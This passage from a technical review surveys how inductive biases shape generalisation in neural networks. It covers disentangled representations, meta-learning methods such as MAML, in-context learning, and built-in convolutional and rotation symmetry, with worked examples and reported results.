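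*Neural Population Geometry and Optimal Coding of Tasks with Shared Latent Structure* suggests that the layout is the right one for such task families. It derives the code with the lowest average error for a simple linear readout, and in that code each variable has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. When examples are few, though, the error depends mainly on the code's dimension and on how strongly the code varies with the variables overall. Overlap between the directions of different variables causes an error that remains however many examples the readout gets.

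### One unit per factor

Machine-learning researchers developed a similar idea, disentangled representations, which isolate each factor behind the data, such as size or colour, ideally in a single unit. In the berry example, the edges of the square would line up with the units' axes. Rotating the square would spread each factor over several units without changing what a linear classifier can do, so having one unit per factor is a stricter requirement than passing the cross-condition test. Bernardi and colleagues rarely found neurons that responded to only one variable.

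Unlabelled data alone cannot identify the real factors behind a set of images. Suppose size and brightness, two independent bell-curve variables of equal spread, generate the images. Their sum and difference, suitably rescaled, are also independent bell-curve variables and can generate exactly the same images, so a learner that sees only the images cannot tell which pair is real. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem arises for any set of two or more independent continuous variables. A method that finds the real factors from unlabelled data alone must therefore rely on inductive biases that happen to suit the data.

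They then trained more than 12,000 autoencoders on seven image collections. An autoencoder compresses an image into a few numbers (here ten) and reconstructs the image from them. The six training methods all added some pressure to keep the numbers independent. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength of pressure together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest.

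To test whether disentanglement reduces the number of examples needed, Locatello and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the true factors from each representation, and divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement did not reliably raise this ratio. They advise caution about the negative result, since few of their networks were well disentangled. The ratio is also an awkward measure, because a representation can score well even if accuracy is poor with both 100 and 10,000 examples.

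Results differed on a harder task. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) built puzzles like those in IQ tests. Each had a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and six possible answers. In each row, one to three factors, such as colour or size, stayed constant. They trained 3,600 reasoning networks on the representations from 360 autoencoders. Early in training, networks using more disentangled representations were clearly more accurate. By the end, this link had faded, and how well the autoencoder could reconstruct its images had become a better predictor of accuracy.

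In this study, "few samples" means up to 640,000 puzzles, because each training step used 32 new puzzles and the benefit was strongest over the first 20,000 steps. The finding is a correlation across networks, though *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) found a similar early benefit in a repeat of the experiment with a different training method. It makes sense that the benefit fades with more training, since a flexible network can learn to untangle a representation given enough data, whereas overlap between variables reduces a linear readout's accuracy however much data it gets.

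### New combinations

Neither study tested combinations of factors that were absent from training, which is where one would most expect separate factors to help. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*. They trained autoencoders on simple pictures of shapes with some combinations left out, then tested whether the networks could redraw the missing ones.

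- Leaving out one narrow combination, small ellipses in the bottom right corner at certain rotations, caused no trouble. Every network could redraw them.
- Leaving out all squares in the right half of the picture defeated every network, although each had seen squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- Leaving out everything in the right half also defeated every network, which is less surprising, since no recombination of familiar values covers that case.

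The degree of disentanglement affected how a network failed but not which tests it passed. Entangled networks tended to draw a blob in the correct place, and disentangled ones drew a familiar shape there instead of a square. Montero and colleagues also removed the first half of the network and fed the true factor values into the half that draws the image. Even with perfectly separated factors, it could not draw a square on the right.

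The berry example helps explain why. A linear classifier can only add up contributions from each direction, so on a flat square whatever it learns about colour from round berries must apply to long ones. The drawing network has no such restriction. It learns what to draw for "square, left" and for "ellipse, right", but many functions that fit those cases disagree about "square, right". Whether learning carries over therefore depends on both the representation and the classifier or network that uses it. Montero and colleagues similarly suggest that separate factors may be necessary, but that a network also needs a way of combining them that keeps them independent. They think the cases that succeeded were interpolation between very similar pictures.

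Part of the failure may come from the step that draws the image. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tested networks that represent each object in a scene separately. These networks still struggled to draw familiar shapes at new rotations, where the outline contains local details they had never drawn, but they succeeded on a new set of shapes whose rotation only rearranged familiar parts. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the link between disentanglement and generalising to new combinations as still under debate.

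### Relations as categories

A relation such as "these three things have the same colour" is more abstract than a colour, because it should also apply to attributes the learner has never practised it on. In *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning*, Jiaqi Shang, Gabriel Kreiman and Haim Sompolinsky made 40 rules by applying relations such as "constant" or "progression" to attributes such as shape or number. A network trained on 35 of the rules and was tested on the other five. For example, it might have trained on "constant number" and a logical rule about shape, but not on "constant shape". In each test, it saw one row of three pictures and had to choose which of two other rows followed the same rule. It picked the row whose representation was nearer to that of the first row.

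The best of four architectures reuses the same relational module for every attribute, which partly builds in the separation between relations and attributes. Its error rate was 26.8%, compared with 27.0% for 25 people on the same puzzles. It also tended to struggle with the same rules as they did, with a rank correlation of 0.62 across 13 pairs of rules. The people had no training on the rules, but they may well have met similar ones earlier in their lives.

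As with context in the monkeys, a network could learn a rule well without learning it abstractly. The networks made fewer errors on arithmetic than on logic when tested on rules from training, but arithmetic rules were the hardest to extend to new attributes. The signal-to-noise formula holds for unseen rules too. Measuring its terms showed that as training moved the centres of the rules' clouds apart, it also reduced the clouds' dimensions, because the network squeezed even the unseen rules into the directions that separated the 35 training rules.

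The researchers then used the formula as a training objective, SNRloss, which increases the signal-to-noise ratio for every pair of training rules. As intended, this gave representations with higher dimension and less overlap than the standard objective, which rewards naming the correct rule. The error on unseen rules was 16.2%, better than the 22.7% from an objective based on prototypes. It was not significantly different from the error with the standard objective, so the improved geometry did not clearly improve accuracy.

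### Rules with exceptions

Real regularities usually have exceptions, and a learner needs some of the tetrahedron's flexibility to store them. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) works out how much this flexibility harms generalisation. The learner sees results between neighbours in a ranking of nine items (1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and so on) and must predict the rest, such as 3 against 7. The exception is that 6 beats 4, which makes a loop because 4 beats 5 and 5 beats 6.

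The number α describes how a pair is represented. At α = 0 the two items occupy separate, perpendicular sets of directions, like the flat square, and at α = 1 every pair has its own direction, like the tetrahedron. In the berry example, α = δ². When α = 0, a linear readout amounts to giving each item a rank, so it predicts unseen pairs correctly but cannot store the exception. When α = 1, it memorises every result but cannot predict unseen pairs.

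Between these extremes, it can do both, but it can also make an error that occurs at neither extreme. The readout combines a rank for each item with a stored correction for each pair it has seen. A standard penalty on large weights keeps the ranks close to zero, which lowers the ranks of items before the loop and raises those of items after it, while the stored corrections fix the results inside the loop. If this effect is strong enough, 3 ranks below 7 and the learner gets that pair wrong. Without the exception, no α below 1 produces this error. The penalty normally protects against overfitting, but here a stronger penalty makes the error more likely.

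Cheng and Lippl tested the predictions by fine-tuning small Llama and Qwen language models on made-up results between sports teams and on poker hands. The models handled a plain ranking well. When the ranking included an exception, they still generalised among items on the same side of the loop, but across the loop some did well and others were wrong more often than chance. When Cheng and Lippl adjusted only the final linear layer of one Qwen model and strengthened the penalty, its accuracy on 3 against 7 fell below chance, while its accuracy on 1 against 3 declined but stayed above chance. The theory covers only fixed representations, and they leave open how networks that change their representations as they learn would handle exceptions.

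## How can a learner acquire its biases from earlier tasks?

Johnston and Fusi's networks developed an abstract representation only after learning several related tasks, and that representation then helped with new tasks of the same kind. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; originally 2000) describes in general terms how this can happen. A learner given a series of related tasks can use some of them to choose a bias for the rest.

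Normally a person gives a learner a set of permitted rules, called a hypothesis space, and the learner picks one rule from it. Baxter's learner gets several hypothesis spaces and must first choose one. It receives some examples of each task in a sample from what Baxter calls an environment, such as all the problems of telling one handwritten character from the others. For each space, it finds the rule that best fits each task and averages the errors of those rules. It then uses only the space with the lowest average error to learn new tasks.

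An earlier task can narrow the rules a learner considers, so that it needs fewer examples on a new one. Suppose items have three yes/no features and the learner has three candidate spaces: rules that use only features 1 and 2, only features 1 and 3, or only features 2 and 3. Each space contains 16 rules, and the three overlap, so there are 38 rules in all. An earlier task with the rule "features 2 and 3 differ" fits only the last space, so the learner discards the other two. A new task then supplies four examples: 000→0, 001→0, 010→1 and 011→1. Of the 16 remaining rules, only "copy feature 2" fits. A learner that still allowed all 38 rules would have four candidates left, because feature 1 is absent from all the examples and the labels might follow a different pattern when it is present.

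Baxter proved that with enough tasks and enough examples of each, a space of rules that does well on the earlier tasks will probably do well on new tasks from the same environment. The guarantee covers average performance across new tasks, so the space can still do badly on some of them. If the best rule in the space for each task has an average error of 5%, then the best rule can have an error of 50% or more on at most one new task in ten.

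Baxter also worked out the case where the bias is a set of k features that a neural network with W weights computes from the input, and each task adds only a simple classifier on top. With T tasks, the number of examples needed per task grows as k + W/T. For 10 features and 100,000 weights, dropping constants, a single task needs about 100,010 examples. With 100,000 tasks, each needs about 11, and a new task needs about 10. However, the number of tasks that the guarantee requires also grows with W. Real problems can need fewer tasks. In an experiment that Baxter describes, a distance measure learned from 400 Japanese characters worked unchanged on 2,600 others.

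Someone still has to supply the candidate spaces, a choice that Baxter calls the learner's hyper-bias. If the only candidate is the space of all 256 rules, the learner has no choice to make and gains nothing from earlier tasks. If no candidate contains good rules for the environment, more tasks will not help. The no-free-lunch problem therefore now applies to choosing the candidate spaces, though Baxter argues that it is often easier to solve there. It is hard to name the right features for recognising characters, but much easier to say that some good set exists and let a neural network search for it.

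### How much the earlier tasks save

Before 2020, theorists had bounds showing that the error on a new task fell as the number of earlier tasks grew, but in these bounds extra examples of each earlier task did not help. In *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) found conditions under which every example from the earlier tasks helps reduce the error.

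In their simplest case, the representation turns an input of d numbers into k numbers, each a weighted sum of the d, where k is much smaller than d. The answer in any task is a weighted sum of those k numbers plus random noise. All tasks share the representation and differ only in the final weights. The learner fits the representation on T earlier tasks with n examples each, freezes it, and fits k final weights to the m examples of the new task. This last step is a linear probe. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the error on the new task is

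$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{dk}{nT}+\frac{k}{m}\right)\quad\text{compared with}\quad \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{m}\ \text{from scratch}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and "error" means how much worse the learner does than the best possible predictor. Each fraction is the number of unknowns divided by the number of examples available to estimate them. The learner estimates the representation's dk weights from all nT earlier examples, and the k final weights from only the m new ones.

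Suppose an input has d = 1,000 numbers, the representation has k = 10, and the learner has trained on T = 100 earlier tasks with n = 1,000 examples each. With m = 50 examples of the new task and σ² = 1, the representation term is 10,000/100,000 = 0.1 and the final-weights term is 10/50 = 0.2, which total 0.3. Learning from scratch gives 1,000/50 = 20, which means only that 50 examples are too few to determine 1,000 weights. Without the earlier tasks, the learner would need about 3,300 examples to reach 0.3.

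| Earlier tasks (T) | New examples (m) | Representation term | Final-weights term | Total | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 20 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 2 |

Adding more earlier tasks soon stops helping, because the final weights must still be learned from the new examples. The figures show how the terms scale but are not predictions, because the theorem requires n to be well above d, and here the two are equal.

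### Why the earlier tasks must differ

The bound holds only if the earlier tasks are diverse. If one of the ten numbers in the true representation encodes ripeness and no earlier task depends on it, training can drop ripeness without increasing the error on those tasks. A probe on the frozen representation will then fail to learn a ripeness task however many examples it gets. Du and colleagues require the final weights of the T earlier tasks to cover all k directions of the representation about evenly, and they require at least 2k earlier tasks.

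The same problem arises in the toy world. If every earlier task had copied feature 2 or its opposite, the space that uses features 1 and 2 would fit those tasks as well as the space that uses features 2 and 3. More tasks of this kind would not help the learner choose between the two spaces.

The bound also requires the earlier inputs to have at least c times the variance of the new inputs in every direction, and its representation term grows by a factor of 1/c. If the earlier inputs have only a tenth of the new inputs' variance in some direction, the 0.1 in the worked example becomes 1. Another assumption is that the new task does not rely on one direction of the representation much more than the others do. Without it, the worked total rises from 0.3 to 1.3, which is still far below 20.

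### MAML: learning a starting point

Du and colleagues' learner fits all its earlier tasks at once. Meta-learning instead trains a model on many small tasks so that it learns new ones faster. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the best-known method, MAML, which is designed to find good starting weights for a network. Let θ be the starting weights and L_i(θ) the error on task i.

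1. Set θ to random values.
2. Draw a batch of tasks, such as "sort photographs into these five kinds of object".
3. For each task, copy θ and take one or a few steps of gradient descent on the task's few labelled examples. With one step, the adapted weights are θ′_i = θ − α∇L_i(θ), where α sets the size of the step.
4. Measure the error of each adapted copy on other examples of its task.
5. Adjust the original θ to reduce the sum of those errors: θ ← θ − β∇Σ L_i(θ′_i), where β sets the size of this step.
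6. Discard the copies and return to step 2.

Step 5 uses the error after adaptation, so MAML can choose a different starting point from ordinary joint training, which minimises the error before adaptation. For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and two tasks, with errors (θ − 1)² and 4(θ + 1)². The total error before adaptation is lowest at θ = −0.6, close to the best weight for the second task. With α = 0.1, however, one gradient step covers 80% of the distance to the best weight in the second task and only 20% in the first. MAML therefore starts at θ = 0.6, closer to the best weight for the first task. After one step, the total error is 0.51 from this start and 1.66 from −0.6.

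The starting weights that MAML learns could help either by allowing large, fast changes throughout the network or by already containing features that new tasks can use as they are. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested these explanations on miniImageNet, a collection of small photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. After MAML training, they froze every layer except the last, which has to change because its five outputs stand for different classes in each task. They then let the network adapt to new five-class tasks. One-shot accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.3%, and five-shot accuracy from 63.1% to 61.0%.

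A simpler method, ANIL, adapts only the last layer, even during training. It scored 46.7% and 61.5% on the same tests. So most of MAML's benefit on these tests came from learning a good representation. Adapting the other layers added a small gain when there were five examples per class.

That raised the question of whether the small practice tasks were necessary. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) merged the training tasks into one ordinary classification problem, with 64 classes for miniImageNet. They then froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to the few examples of each new task. Their main test also included tieredImageNet, a larger collection whose test classes come from different broad categories than its training classes. MetaOptNet, one of the strongest meta-learning methods at the time, used a similar 12-layer network, so the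 comparison with it is fairly even.

| Accuracy on five-class tasks | miniImageNet, one-shot | miniImageNet, five-shot | tieredImageNet, one-shot | tieredImageNet, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOptNet | 62.6% | 78.6% | 66.0% | 81.6% |
| Frozen network and linear classifier | 62.0% | 79.6% | 69.7% | 84.4% |

The simple method did about as well on the smaller collection and better on the larger one. MAML's published one-shot score of 48.7% on miniImageNet came from a much smaller network, so it is weak evidence of how well MAML itself works.

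Reusing features works less well when the new images differ from the old ones. *BOIL*, a variant of MAML, adapts the early layers and keeps the last one fixed. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL beat MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset.

For few-shot image classification, researchers have largely replaced training on small practice tasks with one large round of pretraining followed by a probe or prototypes, as in the CLIP and DINOv3 results. Language models now commonly pick up new tasks from examples in their input. Meta-learning is still useful to researchers who want to give a network a particular bias and study its effect.

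### Practice at combining words

One such bias is a preference for combining concepts systematically. A person who learns a new verb, "dax", can immediately understand "dax twice". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability, and standard networks have often failed tests of it. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to teach a network this ability through practice.

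They first tested 25 people on a made-up language whose words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. "Dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, and "kiki" swaps the sequences on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. Participants saw 14 instructions with their meanings and then worked out 10 new ones. They gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had seen. Many of their mistakes followed a pattern, such as treating every word as the name of one circle.

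Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 100,000 small languages of this kind, each with its own randomly generated rules. In each practice round, the network received solved instructions and had to answer new ones in the same language. The test language was not among the 100,000, and the network's weights stayed frozen during the test, so it had to learn the words from the examples in its input. In the most systematic of ten training runs, its top answer was right on every test instruction. When the researchers sampled answers in proportion to the network's probabilities, 82.4% were right, and 77.8% for the longer sequences.

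The network's human-like mistakes are less of a discovery, because Lake and Baroni put such mistakes into the practice answers at about the rate that people make them. A version trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses less well. The network learned both to make these mistakes and to combine words systematically through training, and its architecture had no special parts for either.

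The approach also worked on two standard tests. In SCAN, a model turns commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions, and in COGS, it turns sentences into logical formulas. The researchers built practice rounds for both by shuffling the meanings of words, so the network had to look up each meaning in the examples.

| New use of known or barely known words | Errors, ordinary training | Errors, with meta-learning |
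|---|---|---|
| SCAN: "jump", seen once, in longer commands | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN: "around right" with new verbs | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN: "opposite right" with new verbs | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS: words in new roles | 6.08% | 0.87% |

Trained with the same method, the network still got every item wrong when SCAN required longer outputs than in training, or when COGS used new and more complex sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when a new task resembles the practice tasks as a whole, even if its individual items are unfamiliar. The network had practised finding new meanings for words, but its SCAN and COGS training included no practice with longer outputs or new structures. Its success on longer sequences in the made-up language suggests that different practice might have helped.

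### Copying a stated prior into a network

The practice tasks can also come from a precise theory of what a learner should prefer. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) starts from a Bayesian model, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis before seeing data and updates those probabilities as data arrive. Each hypothesis is an artificial language made of strings of letters, such as the language containing AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The model builds languages from a few basic operations, such as "one or more copies of", and gives higher probability to languages with short descriptions.

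Bayesian models of this kind learn from few examples but can become impractically slow on large and messy data. To transfer the Bayesian model's bias to a network, McCoy and Griffiths sampled many languages from the model and used them as practice tasks for MAML. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. In each round, a copy of the network trained on some strings from one language, and MAML adjusted the starting weights to reduce the copy's errors on other strings. Transformers learned the bias less well.

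The test used 56 languages that were not in the network's earlier training. The network needed roughly as few examples as an existing Bayesian learner, while an ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many to reach the same score. The network was also an LSTM, with the same architecture and the same procedure for learning each test language. Only the starting weights differed, so the bias they gave the network explains why it needed fewer examples. The Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days to learn a language, and the network took at most two and a half minutes.

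The network could therefore also learn from 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children. McCoy and Griffiths measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With all the data, the network with the transferred bias scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. The bias should matter more when data are scarce, and a small network trained on a thirty-second of the text scored 51.2 with the bias and 57.4 without it. Large networks, however, benefited most with a fairly large share of the data. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that a large network needs a lot of English before it can adapt a bias learned from strings of letters.

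The benefits appeared mainly where the practice languages resembled English. One operation in the Bayesian model repeats a unit any number of times, much as English repeats phrases in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". The network with the transferred bias handled deeper chains of such phrases better than the ordinary network in most of twelve tests. Without the items on these chains, the two networks' accuracy on one set of plausible sentences was 73.3% and 73.2% respectively. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) applied the same method to concepts built from logical rules, and its networks also learned new concepts from few examples.

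### Where in-context learning comes from

Lake and Baroni's network learned a new language from the examples in its input, without any change to its weights. They trained it specifically for this ability, called in-context learning. Large language models acquire the ability from ordinary training on text, without practice tasks designed to teach it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated which features of the training data produce it, in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*.

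One study trained transformers on sequences of eight Omniglot characters, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth character whose label the network had to predict. In most of the experiments, each character always had the same label, so the network could either memorise the label in its weights or, if the character had already appeared in the sequence, copy the label from there. One test used four examples each of two characters absent from training, with labels assigned at random, so memorised labels were useless. Another test left the ninth character out of the first eight, so the network had to rely on labels memorised during training.

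Four changes to the training data strengthened in-context learning.

- **Clustering.** In some sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight. The more sequences of this kind the data contained, the more the network used the context.
- **Many rare classes.** In-context learning improved as the number of character classes rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, which made each class rarer. It needed both many classes and clustering.
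- **Changing labels.** The researchers gave each character several possible labels but kept the label constant within a sequence.
- **Variation within a class.** Networks that saw drawings of each character by 20 different people used the context more than networks that saw one identical image each time.

Text has similar features. A rare name may be absent from most documents but appear ten times in one, and a word such as "bank" changes meaning between documents but usually keeps one meaning within each. Memorising such items is less useful, and the nearby text is often enough to interpret them.

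In these experiments, better in-context learning usually came with worse memory, and in-context learning sometimes appeared early in training and then faded as the network memorised more. The network kept both abilities when some classes were much more common than others. In the best mixture, the second most common class appeared about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on, which is close to the distribution of words in many languages. The network memorised the ten most common classes and used the context for new ones. Recurrent networks of the same size, including LSTMs, did not develop in-context learning on the same data.

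A transformer can learn to use its context through an induction head, a part of the network that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came after it. But if the earlier occurrence lies exactly five places back in every training sequence, the network could do just as well by always copying from a fixed position, a shortcut that will fail as soon as the distance changes. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses how the variety of these distances steers the network towards one mechanism or the other. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, summarises the result as a sharp switch, with varied data producing induction heads and uniform data producing the shortcut. This is another case of the diversity requirement, that training tasks must differ in the same ways that new tasks will.

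*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar threshold between networks that memorise the processes behind their training sequences and networks that learn a general procedure. When the training data contain few distinct processes, memorising is faster and more accurate, so the network memorises. The general procedure works on processes outside the training data, but when a sequence comes from a training process, the memorising network needs fewer examples in the context to predict it equally well. As in the toy world, a learner with a narrower set of hypotheses learns faster as long as that set contains the truth.

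### What pretraining leaves for fine-tuning

Many practical systems do change their weights on a new task through fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained network further on a smaller dataset. Pretraining then acts as a bias by supplying the starting weights. In the earlier puzzle of finding two numbers that sum to 2, gradient descent from 0 and 0 gave 1 and 1. If earlier training had left the numbers at 1.5 and 0, gradient descent on the same data would add 0.25 to each and give 1.75 and 0.25.

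MAML chooses the starting weights for this purpose, whereas ordinary pretraining produces them as a by-product of another goal. McCoy and Griffiths tried pretraining in place of MAML, but it worked poorly and gave them less control over the bias. Engineers can limit how far the weights move from their starting point, which strengthens its influence and helps a model keep what it learned in pretraining. Cheng and Lippl cite this practice as a reason for the penalty on large weights in their model, so the practice may also encourage the ranking errors described earlier. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses the general connection between pretraining and bias mathematically.

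## Do built-in biases cause better generalisation, and do they still matter at scale?

McCoy and Griffiths tested one bias cleanly by comparing two LSTMs that differed only in their starting weights. A test of an architectural bias should likewise change only the architecture, train both networks on the same data until they fit it equally well, and compare their accuracy on new cases. This is hard because changing the architecture usually also changes the number of weights, the amount of computation and the best training settings. A good experiment also includes a control network with an equally strong bias that does not suit the task. If the control improves too, the benefit comes from restricting the network in any way, rather than from the particular bias being tested.

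### Convolution

A convolutional network builds in two assumptions about images: locality (each unit receives input from only a small patch) and weight sharing (every position uses the same filters).

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. A layer that computes ten new numbers at each pixel has 10,240 outputs. If the layer is fully connected, every output depends on every input, so it has about 31 million weights. If each output depends only on a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, which contains 27 numbers, the layer has about 276,000 weights. If all positions also share the same ten filters, it has only 270.

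A wide enough fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional one can, because training could set the unnecessary weights to zero and make the others equal. The advantage of convolution must therefore come from which function training finds. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that this advantage can be very large. Each input in their task is a list of 2d random numbers from a bell curve, and the label depends on whether the squares of the first d numbers add up to more than the squares of the last d. The number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to d² for fully connected networks trained with ordinary gradient descent, but does not depend on d for a small convolutional network.

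The proof relies on a symmetry of the training procedure. If every training and test input is rotated in the same way, each of its 2d numbers becomes a mixture of all of them. A fully connected network whose starting weights are drawn from a bell curve will still learn just as well, because neither those weights nor gradient descent favours the original axes. So if it can learn the original task from some number of examples, it can learn every rotated version from the same number. Li and colleagues identify a family of rotated versions that takes d(d − 1)/2 independent numbers to describe, or 4,950 when d is 100. Each yes/no label supplies at most one bit of information, so the number of labels needed to identify the true version grows with d². The convolutional network adds up the squares in each half of the input and has to learn little more than how to weigh the two sums.

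The task was designed to suit convolution. On a randomly rotated version, the small convolutional network generally could not express the right rule, while the fully connected one would learn as fast as before.

The d² result does not cover Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so favours the original axes. Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap that does. In their task, each input is a row of d pixels, two of them white, and the learner must tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. A fully connected network would learn equally well if the pixels of every row were shuffled in the same way, so nothing built into it reflects which pixels are adjacent. With 1,000 pixels, it needs at least 100 examples to bring its expected error down to 25%, whereas a convolutional network needs about nine examples for a 99%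 chance of making no errors.

### A test with the wrong symmetry

Convolution makes a network equivariant to shifts, and researchers have built in equivariance to rotations in a similar way. If a label stays the same under n rotations of the input, one labelled example gives the label for all n rotated versions, so theory predicts that an equivariant network needs about 1/n as many examples.

*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) came close to the ideal experiment. Each input is a point in a ring, and the labels alternate around the ring like n petals, so rotating a point by 1/n of a full circle doesn't change its label. The equivariant network runs a small network on all n rotated copies of a point and averages the outputs. The control does the same but rotates by 0.7 times the correct angle. An ordinary network processes only the original point. All three networks have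 1,185 weights.

Adly counted the examples each network needed before most training runs reached 80% accuracy. The control did worse than the ordinary network, so a constraint that does not fit the task can be worse than none. Adly considers this the study's clearest result. The benefit of the correct angle is less certain. The main estimate is that each doubling of n cuts the number of examples needed, relative to the ordinary network, by a factor of about 2.4, while theory predicts 2. A more cautious analysis could not rule out zero effect, and a rerun with a finer range of sample sizes was inconclusive.

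A network can get the same benefit without a specialised architecture. When Adly trained an ordinary network on rotated copies and averaged its outputs over rotated copies at test time, the network matched the equivariant one exactly.

### More data and more compute

In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) tested built-in rotation symmetry on nine image collections of 3,300 to 262,000 training images each. They compared ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with an equivariant version, in which a quarter-turn of the image rearranges the representation in a known way. When both were trained from scratch, the equivariant version was more accurate on all nine collections, by 10.26 percentage points on average. It also had about a sixth as many weights, so symmetry was not the only difference.

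The advantage shrank as the collections grew. With N training images, the fitted gain in percentage points is

$$52.74 - 9.72\,\log_{10} N$$

This gives about 14 points at 10,000 images, 4 points at 100,000 and nothing at 267,000. When both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, the ordinary one was 2.84 points ahead.

The reason for the gain is less clear. Accuracy rose by 27.87 points on photographs of aircraft, which are nearly always upright, but by only 1.85 on microscope slides of tissue, which have no natural orientation. One might have expected the reverse. The slides were the largest collection and the aircraft one of the smallest, so size probably explains part of the difference. Orientation is also useful information in a photograph. A version that discarded orientation before the final classifier scored 4.97 points lower than the one that kept it, and training the ordinary network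 on randomly rotated images lowered its accuracy by 7.71 points.

Physical systems make a cleaner test because the laws of motion stay exactly the same when the whole scene rotates. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with one that was equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. Both predicted how rigid objects would move after collisions, using 400,000 simulated scenes.

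With a fixed amount of computation, the equivariant network had a clear advantage when training data were scarce. The standard transformer closed the gap when trained for thousands of passes on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the data. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant network's error was about half the standard transformer's at every compute budget, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The standard transformer's error fell in proportion to the compute raised to the power −0.268, so it would need about 13 times as much compute to match the equivariant network.

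That advantage could disappear in practice, because Brehmer and colleagues compared theoretical operation counts and their equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. They report that two models with the same theoretical count could differ tenfold in training time. They also note that the largest language models use about a million times as much compute as their biggest runs.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) later found that the gap can grow with compute. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecular structures to predict energies and the forces on atoms. Each network's error fell as a power of the compute, and the exponent was larger for networks with more detailed geometric features.

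| Network | Power of compute | Fall in error from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotation symmetry | 0.14 | 28% |
| Equivariant, with simple vectors | 0.17 | 33% |
| Built on distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 44% |
| Equivariant, with high-order features | 0.40 | 60% |

The pattern also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute as training time, but they left out standard transformers because these became unstable at scale. The four networks also differ in more than symmetry, so comparisons within one kind of network are useful. Raising the order of the features from 2 to 4 in the last kind of network also increased the power, but adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry to the unconstrained network's objective did not.

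High-order features take a lot of computation, so engineers usually leave out those above some order, and the bias can then make some targets impossible to learn. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) tried to fit a quantum-mechanical property of gold atoms with equivariant networks of this kind. The networks could not fit the parts of the target whose order was too high for them to represent, even for a single training structure. They fitted some other parts but often generalised no better than a prediction of zero. Utgoff and Mitchell described this problem, in which a learner's language cannot express the concept.

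Abbott and colleagues trained a transformer with no built-in rotation symmetry on randomly rotated molecules and crystals. Its predictions became more accurate and more nearly symmetric as the model grew. It matched or beat published reference models on several properties and ran faster. A network can therefore learn the symmetry well enough to be useful, but building it in may still help, because the models compared were not necessarily trained on equal budgets.

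The direction of the trend therefore depends on the problem and on how much computation it takes to enforce the symmetry. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) describes a comparison on jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Equivariant transformers did better when the task depended on the geometry of the spray, but there was little or no difference in flavour tagging, which identifies the type of quark that produced a jet.

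### Why networks that can memorise still generalise

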